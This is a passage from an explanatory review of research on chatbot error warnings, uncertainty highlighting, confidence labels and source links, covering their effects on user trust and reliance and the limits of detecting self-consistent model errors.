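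Two classroom studies suggest that general warnings can change what students do. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports on an experiment with 252 school students, some of whom learned that the program's teaching character might make mistakes. According to the title, the warning increased help-seeking, though students who ask for more help don't necessarily catch more errors. The same paper reports that in an earlier study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on a model's wrong guidance.

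### Less trust, but not necessarily better decisions

A warning can also change people's opinion of chatbots without changing how they treat a particular answer. In the health experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 116 people saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot, while 384 first read cards about specific risks. Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 among those who saw only the general warning and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how a language model produces such errors had no clear additional effect.

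The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the footer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the people in the footer group who knew least about how language models work were the most confident in their decisions, and making them less sure could be an improvement. After reading the cards, only people with high scores on a two-question knowledge test gained confidence, while those with low scores trusted chatbots less but did not feel better able to decide when to use one.

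Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the cards helped anyone make better decisions, though they call them a corrective for misplaced trust. All participants read the same five conversations with unedited ChatGPT answers, and nobody had to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trust score combined 11 statements, including some about willingness to share one's address or health details, so it covered much more than accuracy. Participants also responded to these statements soon after rating how important each risk was, when the risks were fresh in their minds.

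The experiment also doesn't show what effect the footer has, because it had no group without one. Without the footer, the 3.13 might have been higher or the same. The result shows that several cards with examples reduce trust more than one sentence does.

The cards affected some uses of a chatbot more than others. People who read them leaned less towards chatbots and more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with a condition or impairment. For emotional companionship, people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards. A general warning about errors may seem irrelevant to someone who mainly wants company.

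*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) did test a one-line disclaimer against a comparison group. In the first experiment, 603 people in the United States read one of two articles. Most groups got a one-sided case, written by ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the same ChatGPT warning as the medical students. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated statements about the theory and about their trust in AI.

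The article shifted people's views, and the disclaimer did not measurably reduce the shift. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on those views as if it had one. The evidence about trust in AI was less clear, with the data only 1.6 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect.

Before reading the article, people read a 174-word passage about why AI produces biased or invented content. The passage lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as before. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who become more suspicious may still not know enough economics to find the flaws. Warnings in general have this limit, because making people doubt the source of an argument doesn't give them the missing counterargument.

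In a second experiment, 620 people took part and a 77-word correction reduced the influence of the article it followed, a version with more fabrication. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory. When it was combined with a longer passage about AI's flaws, the article had no detectable influence. It is uncertain whether correcting the content works better than discrediting the source, because the difference between the two on their own wasn't statistically significant.

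These experiments are a hard test for a disclaimer. ChatGPT had slanted the article because the researchers asked it to, so "can make mistakes" didn't really describe the problem. The main measure was agreement with a contested economic theory, which differs from believing a wrong date or acting on it. Still, people who saw a general warning right after a misleading text were no better protected from it.

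*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) also found no consistent link between disclaimers and caution. In this survey, 115 people judged 15 invented medical chats. Depending on the chat, between 50% and 89% would have sought a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and between 41% and about 88% when there wasn't. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without, so the survey can't separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of bad advice.

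### The case for keeping general warnings

A June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. This summary is fair, but the review adds little independent evidence. Only three of the 18 studies in its main table tested a plain general warning: the experiments with medical students, logic questions and the economics article. The review also notes that most studies record whether people rely on an answer, but few record whether they doubted or checked it first. Such a study could make a warning look useless even if it led people to check more answers and find that most were right.

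Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the company that posts the warning advertises the product, and that advertising a chatbot as reliable may undo whatever doubt the warning creates. Experiments leave out this problem.

Even so, there are reasons besides the legal ones to keep the footer. It is easy to add, and the reminder on the logic questions suggests that a short sentence takes readers almost no time. In a product with enormous numbers of users, even a tiny benefit could justify including it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in switching from 15% to 14%, an experiment would need about 20,000 decisions in each group. The medical students made fewer than 300 per group. Experiments that small can show that a footer isn't a strong safeguard, but they can easily miss a small benefit.

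New users have the most to learn from a general warning. Kelley and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that regular users don't need the same statement about mistakes every time they use a chatbot, but that beginners may need it more often. This seems sensible, since people who already know that chatbots make mistakes learn nothing new from being told again.

The weakest argument for general warnings is that they reduce blanket trust. The evidence for this comes mainly from risk cards and long explanations, and the benefit depends on what people do when they doubt an answer. If the chatbot is usually right, readers who discard answers at random lose more right answers than wrong ones. If they check those answers instead, and the checks work, they reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones, though checking takes some time.

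That is a reason to ask people to check answers rather than only warn them that AI makes mistakes. People also seem to prefer being asked to check. Kelley and colleagues had respondents mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5. People may like a phrase without following it, however, and some respondents wanted more information than either phrase gave. One asked how the companies wanted people to double-check, another how often AI is wrong, and a third which categories of answer are more reliable.

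## What a warning about a particular claim changes

A specific warning helps only if software finds the doubtful claims and readers respond sensibly to both marked and unmarked claims.

### How a system decides what to flag

The method that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, score a word's uncertainty as one minus its probability. If a model assigned "1987" a probability of 0.42, the score is 0.58, and the word gets a red background. Since these probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, the method can mark a harmless verb and miss a false date that the model has learned well.

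Repeating the question, as researchers do to estimate internal confidence, avoids the wording problem. The system groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, often with entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*),

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If ten of 15 answers give 1987 and five give 1986, the entropy is 0.64. If all 15 give 1987, it is 0, and the system treats the date as safe.

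So the method cannot detect an error the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They tested several detection methods on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, using four fairly small open models and two collections of trivia and science questions. The table shows averages of their results. Each figure is the chance that a method rates a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one, so guessing would score 50%.

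| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 75% | 56% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 79% | 66% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 88% | 46% |
| Probe (a small program trained to spot errors from the model's internal activity) | 89% | 75% |
| Probe, plus a probe of a second model reading the same answer | 92% | 83% |

The 46% follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues picked these errors by their perfect agreement. The other methods, including the probe, also got worse, which is more informative.

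Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, these errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Those models are now old, so the trend may not extend to current ones. If it does, a growing share of the remaining errors will be undetectable from the model's own signals.

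A second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. On questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The benefit is presumably smaller for mistakes that both models learned from the same web page.

Comparing each claim with retrieved documents also brings in outside evidence, so it can catch an error that the model always makes. But the result depends on the documents. A program looking for support for "1987" would have found it on the same Wikipedia page that could mislead a reader. If no document mentions a claim, the claim may be false or merely obscure.

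### Highlighting that prompts another search

Some of the most encouraging evidence for specific warnings comes from early experiments with now-obsolete models. In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. The AI users took about half as long and did equally well on easy pairs. The last pair was chosen because the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner. On that pair, 47% of the AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

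In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool built on GPT-3, which provided word probabilities. One group saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red and all other measurements in green. Another group saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text. On the difficult pair, 58% chose correctly with both colours, 53% with red alone and 26% with no highlighting.

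The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Some people began by asking the tool to compare both cars directly. Of these people in the two highlighting groups, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on an easy pair, where the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult pair. In the plain-text group, only 2 of 19 followed up on either pair.

The experiment's design made asking again unusually effective. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair, so a follow-up question usually led to the right answer. If a chatbot consistently makes the same error, asking again won't correct it, and the chatbot probably wouldn't have highlighted the error in the first place. The result is good evidence that people act on a well-placed mark when they can check the claim quickly and reliably, but it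 is weak evidence of how often real marks are well placed.

More recent results are less encouraging. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of those answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. People could also search the web and open links.

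Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them do less outside checking, as if the scores were a substitute for it. Neither those scores nor the single score increased agreement, though both made people less confident in their own answers. No design reliably improved accuracy. Each design used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the differences in results may come partly from the estimates, which could be overconfident on wrong answers. In the logic and jar experiment, highlighting made people reject some good advice along with the bad, so shading words can apparently either increase or decrease reliance on the AI.

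### Labels, percentages and source icons

The largest test of specific warnings is an October 2026 paper by Danish and American researchers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 adults in the United States a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. All of them used generative AI at least monthly. The question concerned the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong starting dose was five times the right one. Each person saw one screenshot, in one of six designs:

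| Design | What accompanied the answer |
|---|---|
| Label | "High" or "low" confidence, with a "Learn more" link |
| Bubble | The same rating in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Source icons | Icons for the sources, with no confidence rating |
| Source icons and wording | Icons, plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or advice to double-check |
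| Control | Nothing |

People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Without that information, people could hardly spot the errors. They gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Showing a low confidence rating instead of a high one lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount, from 3.77 to 3.62. Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence ratings with both right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. If right answers had always been marked high confidence and wrong ones low, the gap between them might have doubled to about 0.3 points, since the two effects seem to add up. Even then, a wrong answer marked "low confidence" would have scored about 3.5, on the accurate side of the scale.

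The design made little difference to trust. Labels and source icons produced about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations more trust than percentages, but no design produced significantly more trust than the answer alone. In interviews with eight other AI users, most had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, especially when half of the answers are wrong.

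Once people knew whether the answer was right, the design no longer affected their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence rating, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high-confidence ratings (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should err on the side of caution. The larger drop after high ratings may be partly because they tended to produce more trust to begin with, so it had further to fall.

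The experiment didn't measure whether indicators help people catch errors in practice. Participants had no decision to make and couldn't open the sources shown in the screenshot. The small effects are therefore effects on first impressions, and a label that barely changes a rating might still lead someone to look up a dose.

### Why a link helps and an explanation can mislead

Sources and explanations can affect whether a reader catches an error, even though they aren't warnings. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta also answered each question and got four right. Its answers came with an explanation, three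 links, both or neither. The researchers asked people not to search for themselves.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than with right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

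The explanations were about equally persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 for right answers with an explanation and 5.51 for wrong ones. Wrong answers without an explanation scored 2.81. An explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas sources make it easier to check.

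In the earlier example of a one-minute check and a twenty-minute loss, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5%. A link that cuts the check to 15 seconds lowers that threshold to 1.25%. An explanation doesn't shorten the check, but it may lower the reader's estimate of the chance of an error from, say, 10% to 3%, so that checking no longer seems worthwhile.

Links can only help people who open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, and those who didn't were right 24%. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They still usually ended up with the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally relevant and accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so a link can also reassure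 people who never open it.

A contradiction within an explanation can warn readers that the answer may be wrong. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained one. One of them put Brazil's share of the continent's population at more than two thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The inconsistencies occurred naturally and on particular questions, so the questions may explain some of the difference. Software could look for such contradictions and mark them, which would help the many readers who miss them.

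### When most flags are false alarms

A detector's usefulness depends on how often the chatbot is wrong as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose a detector performs like the specific warning imagined earlier, flagging 80% of wrong claims and, mistakenly, 10% of right ones. If a share *w* of all claims is wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

0.8*w* / (0.8*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 claims from a chatbot that gets 20% of its claims wrong and to 1,000 from one that gets 2% wrong.

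| | 20% of claims wrong | 2% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Right claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are wrong | 5.3% | 0.5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but with the more accurate chatbot, six of every seven flags are false alarms because there are many more right claims to flag by mistake. To keep 67% of its flags correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of right claims to about 0.8%. It may also catch fewer wrong claims, if better models' remaining errors are mostly self-consistent. If it caught 40% of them instead of 80%, with false alarms still at 10%, fewer than 8% of its flags would be correct.

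Checking flagged claims is still worthwhile. With the same one-minute check and twenty-minute loss from a missed error, a reader who skips the check loses an average of 2.8 minutes on a flagged claim, even when only 14% of flagged claims are wrong, and about 0.1 minutes on an unflagged one. The flags therefore show readers which claims are worth checking when checking every claim would take more time than it saved.

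A reader who checks five flagged claims from the more accurate chatbot has a 47% chance of finding no errors, compared with 0.4% for the less accurate one. After this happens a few times, the reader may stop checking, much as people get used to security warnings. A developer could raise the threshold for flagging, which would make each flag more credible but leave more errors unflagged. Another option is to flag only claims where a mistake would have serious consequences.

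### What readers make of unflagged text

Flagging some claims may make the others look verified. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, attached warnings to some false news headlines and left others unmarked. In an experiment with 5,271 people, those who saw warnings rated the marked headlines as less accurate, and the unmarked ones as more accurate, than people who saw no warnings did. A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern when people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified, presumably because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

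A search found no experiment that tested whether flagging one claim in a chatbot's answer makes people more likely to believe the unflagged claims. Each participant in the screenshot experiment saw only one answer, so that experiment can't show how a flag on one claim affects belief in another. Villavicencio and colleagues found higher agreement with shaded words. People may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from others.

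The closest evidence comes from an older study of AI systems that sort things into categories. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people identify fake hotel reviews, types of landscape in satellite images, or species of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's suggestions, and some also saw a note when an item belonged to a type that the AI often got wrong, for example that the AI was 20% accurate for this type. Ten of each person's 30 items belonged to such types, and the AI was right on 95% of the other 20.

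The notes helped people correct the AI on some items but not others. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people with no AI, and the notes removed that disadvantage. On fake reviews, the notes didn't significantly improve accuracy on the items they accompanied. Because there were only two possible answers, people could have been right 80% of the time by reversing suggestions that were right 20% of the time, but they apparently didn't do this. A note that the AI is probably wrong may not be enough for someone who can't judge the item independently.

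Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent change on the 20 items without notes, where people who had seen notes on other items relied on the AI more than people who saw only its suggestions. For the reviews, this seems to have raised accuracy on those items by about seven points, though the paper reports no significant difference between the two groups. The extra reliance helped because the AI was nearly always right on those items. If the notes had covered only some of the AI's weak spots, the same extra reliance would have led people to accept more errors.

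Some extra trust in unflagged claims is therefore reasonable. In the calculation with 20% of claims wrong, the absence of a flag lowers the chance of an error to about 5%. It is still a mistake to treat that chance as zero, particularly in a long answer. If errors were independent, an answer with 20 unflagged claims would have about a 66% chance of containing at least one. With a weaker detector that caught only 30% of wrong claims, 16% of unflagged claims would be wrong, only slightly below the 20% for all claims.

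Marks meant to help readers find the evidence can have a similar effect. *HoT* (2025) describes a method for making a model highlight the facts in its answer and link them to matching facts in the question. The paper warns that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers, and tests having another model rate its confidence in each highlight. The lowest rating, low confidence, was more than twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, but still applied to only 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers.

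A chatbot could follow the headline experiment and mark verified claims as well as doubtful ones, so that readers could see which claims were unchecked. Every marked claim would need an actual check, and readers may assume one even where none took place. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took "high confidence" to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".
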